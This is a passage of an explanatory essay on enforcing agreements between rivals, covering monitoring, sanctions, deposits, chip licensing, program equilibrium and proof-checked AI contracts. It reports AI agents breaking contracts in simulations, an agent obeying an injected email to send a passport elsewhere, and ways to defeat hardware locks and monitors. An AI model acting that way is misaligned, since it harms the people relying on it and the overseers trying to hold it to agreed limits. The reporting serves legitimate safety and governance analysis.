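2. It estimates how deforestation the following year changed with the part of policing that clouds explain.

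Cloudy weather could itself affect deforestation, so the study adjusts for rainfall and temperature. It also adjusts for crop prices and lasting differences between municipalities. Its deforestation figures come from the older annual programme, which has sharper images, and it adjusts for areas that clouds hid from that programme too.

An ordinary regression found practically no effect of policing on deforestation. But with the cloud method, Assunção and colleagues estimate that 50% more monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation by about 25%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 48%. An earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), found no evidence that offenders had simply moved to neighbouring areas.

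They also simulated what would have happened with less policing.

| Scenario, 2007–2016 | Forest cleared |
|---|---|
| What happened | 69,500 km² |
| Policing at the level before DETER | 279,000 km² |
| No monitoring or policing | 338,000 km² |

These totals are less certain than the 25% estimate because they apply a relationship measured from differences in cloud cover to a hypothetical case with hardly any police. The study also can't separate the effect of fearing capture from the effect of losing equipment, or show what effect the alerts would have had if Ibama had ignored them.

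Still, Brazil's results and UNEP's both suggest that monitoring has more effect when an agency can act on what it finds. DETER used coarser images and simpler image comparison than UNEP does, but Ibama could act within days and impose real penalties. UNEP has no such agency behind it. However, Brazil was enforcing its own laws on its own territory, and rivals have no equivalent agency that they would both allow in.

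### Whether to help violators or punish them

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly mean to keep the treaties they sign, because they helped write the terms and because reconsidering every obligation each time it became inconvenient would take a lot of work. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to comply, or the changes take time. Sanctions are expensive and governments seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes's preferred approach, known as the management school, is to clarify the rules, publish how each state is doing, offer practical help, and press states that fall short to explain themselves.

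George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply so often because they sign treaties that require little of them. A country that expects its emissions to fall by 5% anyway can promise a 5% cut and keep that promise without inspectors. If it promises 30%, it gains much more by cheating, so the agreement needs a larger penalty. Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and they argue that deep agreements need enforcement, a position known as the enforcement school.

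A high compliance rate can't settle the argument, for much the same reason that a count of fines couldn't in Brazil. Governments that expect weak enforcement tend to negotiate shallow agreements and then comply with them.

The methane alerts provide some evidence for both schools. The response rate rose from 1% to 13% without any penalties, and UNEP is now training officials to interpret alerts, as the management school would advise. By November, 13 countries were answering at least 80% of theirs. But most alerts still go unanswered, and countries in the Global Methane Pledge promise only to work towards a collective cut of 30% by 2030 and face no penalty if they do nothing.

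### The missile treaty that ended with its penalty

The INF Treaty of 1987 required deep cuts. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

According to American officials, Russia began secretly testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had exploited this exception. Russia flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, he said, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible to an observer who didn't know that both used the same missile.

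The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia first denied having such a missile, then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was 480 km. It also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers, but this could not show how far the missile flies. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August.

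The management school's remedies were tried for years in this case. Experts from the two governments met repeatedly, and the United States says it raised the issue more than 30 times. If Coats was right, Russia understood its obligations and could meet them, but was using the treaty's exception to hide a violation.

The enforcement school explains more, but the case does not fit it well either. The main penalty available was to end the treaty, and Vladimir Putin had complained as early as 2007 that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests. Ending it freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. In the repeated dilemma, the threat of a breakdown deters cheating because both sides do worse without the agreement. A party that would be just as happy without it needs some other reason to comply, and the modest American sanctions on two Russian companies in 2017 were not enough.

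### Sanctions on Iran that returned by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a stronger penalty, known as snapback. Normally a single permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, turned the veto around:

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of a serious breach.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
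3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so Russia and China could not protect Iran alone.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received 4 of the 9 votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received 4, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The response stage took a month, compared with 15 months in 2005–2006.

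The mechanism was not fully automatic, because someone still had to decide who was entitled to use it. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disputed its right to do so, and the Council took no action.

It also did not make anyone apply the sanctions. Iran, Russia and China called the sanctions' return legally void. Iran then abandoned a deal to resume inspections that it had reached with the IAEA only weeks earlier, so the penalty reduced what access the monitors still had. Its effect on Iran's conduct is hard to judge, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

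The two cases support Downs and colleagues' view that deep agreements need penalties, but they also show how hard it is to find a penalty that hurts the violator and that other states will carry out. The management school seems more useful for minor breaches. If a small company under an AI agreement files its chip declaration late, a phone call and some help with the form will probably be enough. But with a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, months of friendly clarification would give the owner time to finish the training run.

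### An AI arbitrator

An AI adjudicator could take over the judgement stage. In an ambitious version, the parties would first confirm that the system had understood their agreement correctly. When a dispute arose, it would collect the relevant records, question each side in private, consider the case from several points of view, and issue a decision with reasons. A party that disagreed with the decision could pay a small fee for a fuller automated review, or a larger fee for review by a human. If this made disputes cheap to settle, parties could make agreements that they now avoid because disputes would cost too much.

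The version in use is much narrower. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch it handled only construction disputes between two parties who had both agreed to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. The system drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. Courts can then enforce the decision, which is rarely possible between rival states.

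Research on AI judges has mostly tested how they apply the law. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent supported. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were little affected by sympathy for the defendant, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and little affected by precedent. An unpopular government might welcome a judge that sympathy doesn't easily sway. But the facts in the appeal were already settled, so the study didn't test whether AI could resolve a dispute like the one over the INF treaty, in which the two sides disagreed about the facts.

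The evidence on disputed facts is more limited and not very encouraging. Rowstron's auditor often changed its answers to broad questions when it examined the same code again, and the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were much less accurate on one dataset than on another. Neither test involved two parties submitting conflicting evidence about an event in the physical world. Current systems have no dependable way to resolve such conflicts. An arbitrator would also need to have no bias towards either side's country.

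The INF dispute centered on a narrow question, whether the missile in the long flights matched the one in the short flights. To answer it, an AI arbitrator would have needed American tracking data and Russian design records, both secret. A confidential AI auditor could have read them without showing either side the other's files. But each government could have submitted forgeries, and Russia had little reason to accept an arbitrator that might rule against it.

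The parties would therefore have to accept the arbitrator before any dispute began, and set deadlines that apply even if one of them stops cooperating. They could agree, for example, that a party which withholds requested records for 14 days loses on the point they concern. Without such a rule, a party could delay a case for months by withholding documents, even if an AI could decide it within an hour of receiving them.

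Running the system alongside human arbitrators for a few years would be a sensible start. Only the arbitrators' decisions would take effect, and researchers could study each case where the system disagreed with them. This would measure the system's agreement with the arbitrators rather than its accuracy, because in many disputes nobody learns for certain what happened.

### Automatic penalties and false alarms

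If an AI system can detect a breach and judge it, the parties could also make the penalty automatic. This would prevent stalling at the last step, but it would also remove the last chance for someone to notice that the accusation is wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, only 9 or 10 of the monitor's 59 or so alarms were correct, but an automatic rule would impose a penalty for every alarm. Suppose instead that a council reviews the alarms and, because of politics and caution, imposes penalties for only half of the real breaches, but also for 5% of the false alarms. It would impose about 5 deserved penalties and 2 or 3 undeserved ones.

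Which is better depends on how much good a deserved penalty does compared with the harm of an undeserved one. Call these *B* and *H*. Let *k* be the number of false alarms for each correct one, and let *q* and *r* be the shares of correct and false alarms that the council would penalise. For each correct alarm, the automatic rule adds 1 − *q* deserved penalties and *k*(1 − *r*) undeserved ones, so it is better when

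(1 − *q*)*B* > *k*(1 − *r*)*H*.

With the first check alone, *k* is about 5.2, and the good done by a deserved penalty (*B*) would have to be about ten times the harm done by an undeserved one (*H*). A second, independent check cuts *k* to about 0.27, so *B* only has to be about half of *H*. If the accused also has an ally who would veto any penalty, *q* is zero, and *B* only has to be about a quarter of *H*. The case for automatic penalties is therefore strongest when alarms are reliable and the council can't be relied on to penalize a breach.

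A wrong penalty may also provoke retaliation, which makes *H* larger. A council can resolve a false alarm by asking questions and quietly dropping the case. But a party that knows it can talk its way out of every accusation has less to fear from a correct accusation.

Existing agreements compromise between the two. Snapback leaves the accusation to governments and makes only the consequence automatic. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The World Trade Organization adopts a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the losing country can appeal first, and the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments to it. The loser can therefore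 suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing, so a default rule works only if it covers every stage.

Under an AI agreement, the first automatic response to a suspected breach could be easy to undo. For example, if two kinds of sensor raised an alarm at a declared data centre, the operator might have 48 hours to let inspectors re-run the suspicious job, and would otherwise have to switch off that part of the site. An honest operator that cooperated would lose two days at most. Governments would still decide on sanctions, which do more damage and are harder to reverse. Requiring a deposit in advance would make the first step harder to ignore.

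The deadlines have to match how quickly the breach can be completed. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. If inspectors discovered the run on its first day and the penalty had the same 30-day delay as the Iran sanctions, the model would be finished before the penalty took effect.

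## Commitment devices built into money, hardware and software

Rivals can avoid delays in punishing a breach by setting up the penalty before anyone is tempted to cheat, or by making the forbidden act fail. These commitment devices use money, chips or software, and they differ most in who could undo them.

| Device | What the parties fix in advance | What triggers it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
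| Deposit with a third party | The sum, the custodian and the rule for returning it | A verdict that the depositor broke the agreement | The custodian, or the government of the country where the money sits |
| Chip licences that expire | Who must sign each renewal, and how much work it allows | A signature that doesn't arrive | Anyone who can break the chip's security or steal a signing key |
| A rule-enforcing processor beside each chip | The rules, and who may change them | A job that breaks a rule | Anyone who can open the casing without disabling the chip |
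| Programs that read one another | Each party's program | The code of the other party's program | A party that runs a different program from the one it showed |
| A contract that demands proofs | The clauses, the goal and the permitted tools | An action without a valid proof, or a proof that the job is complete | Whoever hosts the machine that checks the proofs |
| AI agents that obey a treaty | The treaty text and the agents' training | An instruction that would breach the treaty | The government that runs the agents |

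### Deposits that a cheat would lose

The simplest device is a deposit that a custodian returns only to a party that complied. It has to be large enough to make cheating a bad bet. Let *g* be the gain from a breach that nobody notices, *d* the detection probability and *D* the deposit. An undetected cheat gains *g* and gets its deposit back. A detected cheat loses *D* and, if inspectors shut the project down in time, gains nothing. Cheating doesn't pay on average when

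*dD* ≥ (1 − *d*)*g*, or *D* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

With a gain of 10 and a detection probability of 0.4, the deposit must be at least 10 × 0.6/0.4, or 15. If the cheat keeps its gain even after inspectors catch it, the deposit must be at least 10/0.4, or 25.

The required deposit grows quickly as monitoring gets worse. For the same gain of 10, it is about 1 at a detection probability of 90%, 90 at 10%, and 990 at 1%. False alarms raise it further. If an honest party loses its deposit by mistake with probability *f*, the denominator becomes *d* − *f*. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the deposit in the example from 15 to about 17. An honest party can then expect to lose about 0.9 per period, which may discourage it from joining. Once *f* is as high as *d*, honest parties lose their deposits as often as cheats do, and no deposit is large enough to deter cheating.

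The formula suits companies better than states. An auditor can estimate what a cloud company would earn from an illegal job, but nobody can estimate what a decisive weapon would be worth to a state. A state that gained one might also be able to take its deposit back.

Iran and the United States used something like a deposit after the hostage crisis. Under the Algiers Accords of 1981, $1 billion of Iranian money that Washington had frozen went into an account at a Dutch bank, in the name of Algeria's central bank. The account paid American claims that a joint tribunal upheld, which came to more than $2 billion over the years, although the two governments had no diplomatic relations. Iran had also promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Unlike payments from money already in the account, this depended on Iran keeping its word, and it stopped adding money in the 1990s.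 In 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran was in breach.

A custodian may also be under someone else's control. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The freeze showed that money held abroad can be used to penalize its owner, and gave other governments a reason to keep their reserves at home.

### Chips that stop without a new licence

A state that needs AI chips may fear losing their use more than it fears losing money. Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it has a valid licence, and it needs no internet connection to check one. In 2024 James Petrie described a version that works through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip:

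1. The chip maker installs firmware that can recognise the digital signatures of the parties whose permission the chip needs.
2. Those parties sign a licence that names the chip and the amount of work it may do.
3. The firmware checks the signatures and counts the work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new licence.

Petrie had a regulator in mind, but in an agreement between rivals, the firmware could require a signature from each side. A kill switch stops a chip when an order arrives, so the owner can defeat it by blocking the order. Blocking messages wouldn't defeat a licence, because it runs out unless a renewal arrives. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include offline licensing and four include kill switches.

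The size of the allowance limits how much computation a breakout can use. If 10,000 H100 chips have just received 30-day licences when their owner breaks the agreement, they can still finish a 29-day training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With seven-day licences, they could perform only about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But shorter licences also leave less time to settle a dispute or repair a fault before the chips that run ordinary services stop too.

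A licence limits how much work a chip does, regardless of the kind of work. Petrie and several colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would enforce rules about the work itself. A small extra processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing and check what the chip was doing. It could, for instance, let small groups of chips exchange data quickly but slow down traffic between groups, which would make very large training runs impractical. Five of the eight proposals include limits of this kind on communication between chips. The parties could change the rules later, but only with the signatures they had agreed to require. They may need to, because nobody knows which rules an AI agreement will need in five years.

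Licensing is closer to use than the extra processor and its casing, which still appear to be mainly at the design stage. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support licensing within about a year if they had certain common security features, and public documents suggested that the H100 did. Neither device has been tested in a real dispute between states, and politics may hold them back as much as engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips it sold there. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

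A state that holds the chips can try to escape its commitment in several ways. It can refuse the firmware update, but its rivals would know. It can look for a flaw in the firmware, and a flaw that works on one chip probably works on all chips of that type. It can also attack the hardware, for example to reset the counter. The cheap attack on Intel's attestation keys showed that this is realistic. But the state may have to repeat a physical attack on every chip. If each chip took two hours, 100 technicians working eight-hour days would need 250 days to attack 100,000 chips.

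Finally, a state can use chips that never had a lock. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude older and general-purpose chips without built-in security from their analysis, and call it an open question whether devices outside the chip could cover every case. A hardware lock therefore mainly delays a violation, which matters a great deal if the danger is a breakout.

### Programs that read one another

Software can remove the delay between a breach and the response. Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of the one-round dilemma, A and B don't choose directly. Each submits a program that chooses on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code first. A might submit this rule:

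*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the promise. Otherwise, break it.*

If B submits the same rule, both programs keep the promise and each party gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program breaks the promise and B gets at most 1. B cannot get the 5, because A's program reads B's code before it acts. The same holds for A, so neither gains by switching to another program, even though there is only one round and no later chance to punish.

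The rule is fragile because one extra space makes two programs different. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, and others that simulate the other program and copy its choice. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so each cooperates without simulating in a small share of cases. If that share is 10%, two such programs always end up cooperating. A program that never cooperates gets 5 from such a program 10% of the time and 1 the other 90%, for an average of 1.4.

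A government that commits itself through a program could show its rival one program and run another. Hardware attestation could establish which program is running, provided that both sides trust the hardware. The program must also control something that matters, such as the release of deposits or the signing of chip licences, because an army can ignore a program that only announces intentions. Large AI models are poorly suited to this role because reading their weights reveals little about what they will do.

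### A contract that demands a proof before each action

An AI agent can be held to a contract without anyone inspecting its internal workings. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system called the Airlock, which stands between an agent and the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof, which is easy even when the proof was hard to find.

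In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa within 30 days. The family can't inspect the agent, so the contract sets three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- the agent commits at most €2,000, including fees;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
- every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

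The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 in escrow. The agency receives the money only when the job is complete. No formula can measure whether a hotel is good, so the two sides also choose an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels.

The agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement the agent has to prove is false. The checker rejects the attempted proof, and the booking doesn't happen. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then finds the Aurora, which gets an 8, and books one night there for €900.

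The budget clause shows what a proof has to cover. Write *C* for the clauses, *s* for the state of the records before an action, and *s*′ for any state that could arise while the action is under way. The agent must prove that

if the action can lead from *s* to *s*′, then *C* holds in *s*′,

for every possible *s*′ and for every *s* that fits what the agent can see. After the Aurora booking, €1,100 remains. If the agent asks to book the next night for up to €1,000, the total can't exceed €1,900, and a proof exists. If it asks for up to €1,200, the total could reach €2,100, and there is no valid proof. The family doesn't have to set a limit for each night, which leaves the agent free to spend more on one and less on another.

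An email then tells the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries, and the checker rejects the proof because the address isn't the consulate's, so the Airlock doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also tries to claim its fee while the visa is still pending, and fails again. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate had refused the visa or the 30 days had run out, the family would have received a refund.

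Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold for any agent, including a malicious one. First, the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. Second, the contract has at most one of three outcomes: it never starts, it pays out because the agent reached the goal, or it terminates on agreed terms such as a refund. A contract with a deadline is certain to end. The full set of results, including safety in the real world, depends on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest.

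| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The models of the tools cover everything that can happen during an action | A hotel adds a charge that the model left out |
| The contract starts within its clauses, and the Airlock's own steps keep it there | The Airlock starts the refund too late to meet the deadline |
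| The Airlock runs as designed | Its host tampers with the machine |
| The records describe the world correctly | A hotel confirms a room that it doesn't have |
| The clauses capture what the parties want | The agent books three nights in three different cities, which the written goal allows |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds another internet connection |

A program called Lean has checked the mathematics. We don't yet know whether agents can find proofs quickly enough, and with little enough compute, to do useful work. The design so far covers only one agent under one contract.

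Rivals could use an Airlock to hold a deposit, or the keys that sign chip licences, and release them on proof that an agreed audit found no violations. The host would then have a strong motive to tamper with the machine. Even if no one tampered with it, the Airlock would respond to a forged audit just as it would to a genuine one.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Proofs need precise clauses, but treaties are written in ordinary language. Matthijs Maas and colleagues have proposed treaty-following AI agents, which would carry out their government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty. The agent would have to interpret the treaty, as a government lawyer does now. If the November understanding became a treaty, an agent controlling a drone fleet could refuse to launch a major attack that no officer had approved.

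A government could train an AI agent to refuse an act, or it could build outside systems that block the act. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training to driving lessons, and outside systems to traffic lights and roundabouts. They consider the two approaches complementary in many cases, and list commitment devices among the outside systems that agents could use.

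So far, AI agents look unreliable at keeping agreements voluntarily. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had AI agents negotiate a catering contract as customer and supplier, then carry it out over several simulated weeks in which prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Nothing forced the agents to keep the contract, and they broke it in 16–90% of runs, even when their partners were complying. Making the contract easier to keep didn't help. When the agents were instructed not to break it, or institutions gave them a reason not to, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%, but their earnings also fell.

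Even at a breach rate of 2.8%, an agent that carried out 100 such contracts would have a 94% chance of breaking at least one, if the breaches were independent. Agents trained specifically to follow a treaty might do much better, since the ones in the experiment were trying to make money.

The larger difficulty is that each government chooses its own agents, so one that wanted to break the treaty could replace a treaty-following agent with a different one, or with a person. Its rival would have to check which agents were running everywhere a breach could occur. Such agents seem more useful against breaches the government doesn't want, such as an attack by a commander who exceeds his orders.

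### Contracts between AI agents

Agents may also come to negotiate agreements themselves. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has a programme on how agents that don't trust one another can make secure deals. The programme's web page, *Scaling Trust*, lists a budget of nearly £50 million for open-source tools, basic research and a public testing ground called the Arena.

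The programme's founding document, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes how the Arena will score agents separately for completing tasks and for respecting security rules, while hostile agents try to make them break those rules. ARIA had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

ARIA thinks that agents could make some commitments that people can't. A lender's agent might examine a customer's financial history, make its decision, and then prove that it had erased the data, whereas a human loan officer can only promise to forget it. The same ability would help an AI auditor that has to read a rival's military records.

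ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists 14 short studies that preceded the programme. In one, Samuele Marro and his colleagues had agents negotiate agreements and turn them into smart contracts. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says agents can set up enforcement systems that "cannot be undermined", but he gives no success rates.

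*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game to show more clearly what a binding contract adds. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. On some boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs one of Red's chips. Without a contract, Red might give up the chip and get nothing back.

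Suppose Red would score 70 alone and Blue would score nothing. Giving Blue a chip lowers Red's score by 5 and lets Blue finish with 75. If a contract automatically moves 10 of Blue's points to Red at the end, Red finishes with 75 and Blue with 65. Both are better off, and Red doesn't have to trust Blue.

Wyse and colleagues tested two kinds of contract that ran as code and one in ordinary language, which an AI judge interpreted at each turn. They found that contracts could produce better joint results than trading alone. But each model played against a copy of itself, and the game's software carried out every transfer. Rivals would use different models and would have to find someone to carry out the transfers.

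### Missing clauses and wrong verdicts

A commitment device enforces only the terms written into a contract, and contracts leave things out. In the catering experiment, the agents added clauses for unexpected events only when prompted. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. Chan and colleagues point out that commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, but this evidence suggests that agents do neither reliably.

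Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could search for outcomes that satisfy an agreement's text but that nobody wants, such as a flight and a hotel on different dates, and show them to the parties before they sign. This could work well for purchases but may be less welcome in diplomacy, where governments sometimes leave a term vague because they can't agree on its meaning. If an assistant asked Washington and Beijing whether a one-second glance by an officer counts as human involvement, the two governments might abandon their understanding.

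Commitment devices also carry out any mistakes written into them. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and withdrew about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $50 million at the time. The code permitted the withdrawals. Most of the people who ran the network then agreed to alter its records and return the money, which showed that a smart contract binds only as long as those who run the network let it.

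The parties can plan for errors by keeping automatic penalties small, allowing time for appeals, or agreeing on how to reverse a wrong decision. Chan and colleagues recommend developing such reversals, which they call rollbacks, for agents in general. But any way to undo a mistake also weakens the commitment. A 14-day appeal period that protects an honest party from a false alarm also gives a cheat 14 more days to train its model. Appeals therefore make most sense for breaches that take a long time to benefit the cheat.

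### What happens when a state takes the assets or leaves

Critics can fairly conclude that no device binds a state determined to escape its commitments. Its government can send soldiers to seize any chips, gold or Airlock on its territory. It can also leave the agreement, as the United States left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty.

The parties can still decide in advance what each would lose by leaving. If A has placed a deposit in a neutral country, A forfeits it by withdrawing. If A's chips need B's signature every week, B can respond to a withdrawal by no longer signing, and the chips will stop working within a week. Both effects are stronger if the treaty requires notice of withdrawal, as the INF Treaty did with its six-month period, and the custodian keeps the deposit until the notice period ends.

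Seizing the assets is also hard to hide, so if A can defeat a device only by force, it would have to cheat openly. Open cheating is easier to deter, as long as B can respond. A state that first stockpiled unlocked chips or moved its money home could lose little by leaving the agreement, so monitors would have to watch for those preparations as well as for the breach.

### The same devices can enforce threats

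The ability to make a promise credible also makes a threat credible. Suppose that, before B chooses a program, A submits one that keeps the promise only if B's program keeps it too and gives A 1.5 points. Otherwise, A's program breaks the promise. B gets 1.5 points by giving in and at most 1 by refusing, so it gives in, and A gets 4.5. B might doubt a person who made this threat, because carrying it out would hurt A too, but it has to believe the program.

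If A and B both submit programs that demand a payment and refuse to make one, both break the promise and get 1 each. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, before it has thought carefully about what the other might do. Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). States have already automated parts of such threats. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could relay orders to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders, although accounts differ on how much it left to human officers.

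A lock that needs two signatures also gives each signer power over the other. B could refuse to renew the licences for A's chips until A dropped a tariff unrelated to AI. The parties could guard against this by letting a neutral third party sign in B's place when A has complied. They could also make the locks mutual, so that B's chips stop working whenever B withholds a signature without good reason. Mutual locks restrain B only if B depends on its chips about as much as A depends on its own.

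An agreement that satisfies both parties can still harm outsiders. Companies that agree to keep prices high face the same dilemma as A and B, and customers benefit when one company cheats. If each company's AI agent put up a deposit that it would lose by cutting prices, the cartel could last much longer. ARIA lists collusion against people among the risks of teaching agents cryptography.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that stronger commitments can support harmful coordination and threats. They suggest that some contracts should require approval or public disclosure before an Airlock accepts them, and that hosts could restrict what the Airlock's tools can do. These measures might work if there were only a few large hosts, all under one country's laws. But the design lets anyone host an Airlock, so a cartel that one host turned away could set up its own.

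## Agreements among many states and companies

When one of ten parties to an agreement breaks a promise, the damage spreads over the other nine, and each may hope that another will respond. With only two parties, the injured one knows that any response is up to it.

Suppose that ten states or companies are each deciding whether to hold back from something dangerous. Joining costs a party 3 and gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 1. If *m* parties join,

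a member gets *m* − 3, and an outsider gets *m*.

A party that joins alone gets 1 − 3, or −2. Joining leaves a party 2 worse off however many others have joined, so nobody joins and all ten get 0. If they all joined, each would get 7.

Economists say a party is free riding when it benefits from an agreement without contributing to it. Free riding is especially tempting in a large group, because the other members may keep to the agreement anyway. Suppose ten members each get a payoff of 7. If one leaves, it gets 9, and the other nine still get 6 each.

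The nine could punish the free rider by breaking their own promises, as A would punish B, but they would then lose the benefit of one another's restraint. Sanctions aimed only at the free rider avoid this, but whoever imposes them bears a loss. Suppose the loss totals 2 and the sanctions bring the free rider back into compliance, which is worth 1 to each of the nine. The nine together gain 7, but a member that bears the whole loss ends up 1 worse off, so each has a reason to wait for another to act.

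Outsiders to an AI agreement may gain more than extra safety, because they can catch up while its members hold back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

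### Promises that wait for other promises

An assurance contract binds its signatories only if a required number of parties, called the threshold, sign it. A party can therefore sign early without the risk of being bound alone.

With a threshold of four, four signatories get 1 each and the six outsiders get 4 each. None of the four wants to leave, since leaving would end the deal and reduce that party's payoff to 0. But a fifth party has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. Every party would rather be an outsider than a member, so they may all wait a long time for four others to sign.

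With a threshold of ten, no party can benefit from the agreement without signing it. If the other nine have signed, the tenth gets 7 by signing and 0 by refusing. If some of the others haven't signed, it loses nothing by signing. Signing therefore never leaves a party worse off.

The drawback of requiring all ten parties to sign is that any one of them can block the deal. Suppose each party wants to sign but has a 10% chance of failing to, perhaps because its parliament votes against it. If those chances are independent, all ten sign only 35% of the time. At least eight would sign 93% of the time, but a threshold of eight would again tempt parties to stay out, since outsiders would get 8 and members 5.

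A party can also demand payment for its signature. The tenth signature is worth 7 to each of the other nine parties, or 63 in total, so the tenth party might ask for most of that. If two parties each demand 40, the other eight won't pay the total of 80, because the deal is worth only 56 to them.

### Minimum participation and clubs

A threshold also has to be believable. Suppose nine parties have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine could abandon the deal and get 0 each, or lower the threshold to nine and get 6 each. They would probably lower it, which would give the tenth party 9 instead of the 7 it would get by signing. A party that expects this has a good reason to refuse.

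In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined which treaties survive such temptations. He found that a treaty can hold many countries together only when full cooperation would gain them little. In the ten-party example, a member's departure is certain to end the deal only if the group is the smallest one that gains anything. When joining costs 3, that group has four members. If joining cost 8, the group would have nine members, but each would gain only 1, and full cooperation would give each party just 2.

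Treaties often combine a threshold for taking effect with measures that make staying out less attractive. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett credited the trade restrictions with much of the treaty's success, and every UN member has since joined.

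In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would agree on a minimum carbon price and penalise non-members with a tariff on all imports from them. In his simulations, no club that cut emissions substantially lasted without the tariff, but a tariff of a few per cent drew in most regions when the carbon price was moderate.

In the ten-party example, suppose each member imposes a tariff that costs every outsider 0.5. Once the club has five members, an outsider gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 but would get 6 − 3 = 3 by joining. It therefore joins, and each new member's tariff adds to the pressure on the remaining outsiders until all ten are members.

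| Arrangement | Who joins | What members get | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promises | Nobody | – | 0 | Joining alone costs 2 |
| Threshold of four | Four parties | 1 | 4 | Everyone would rather be an outsider |
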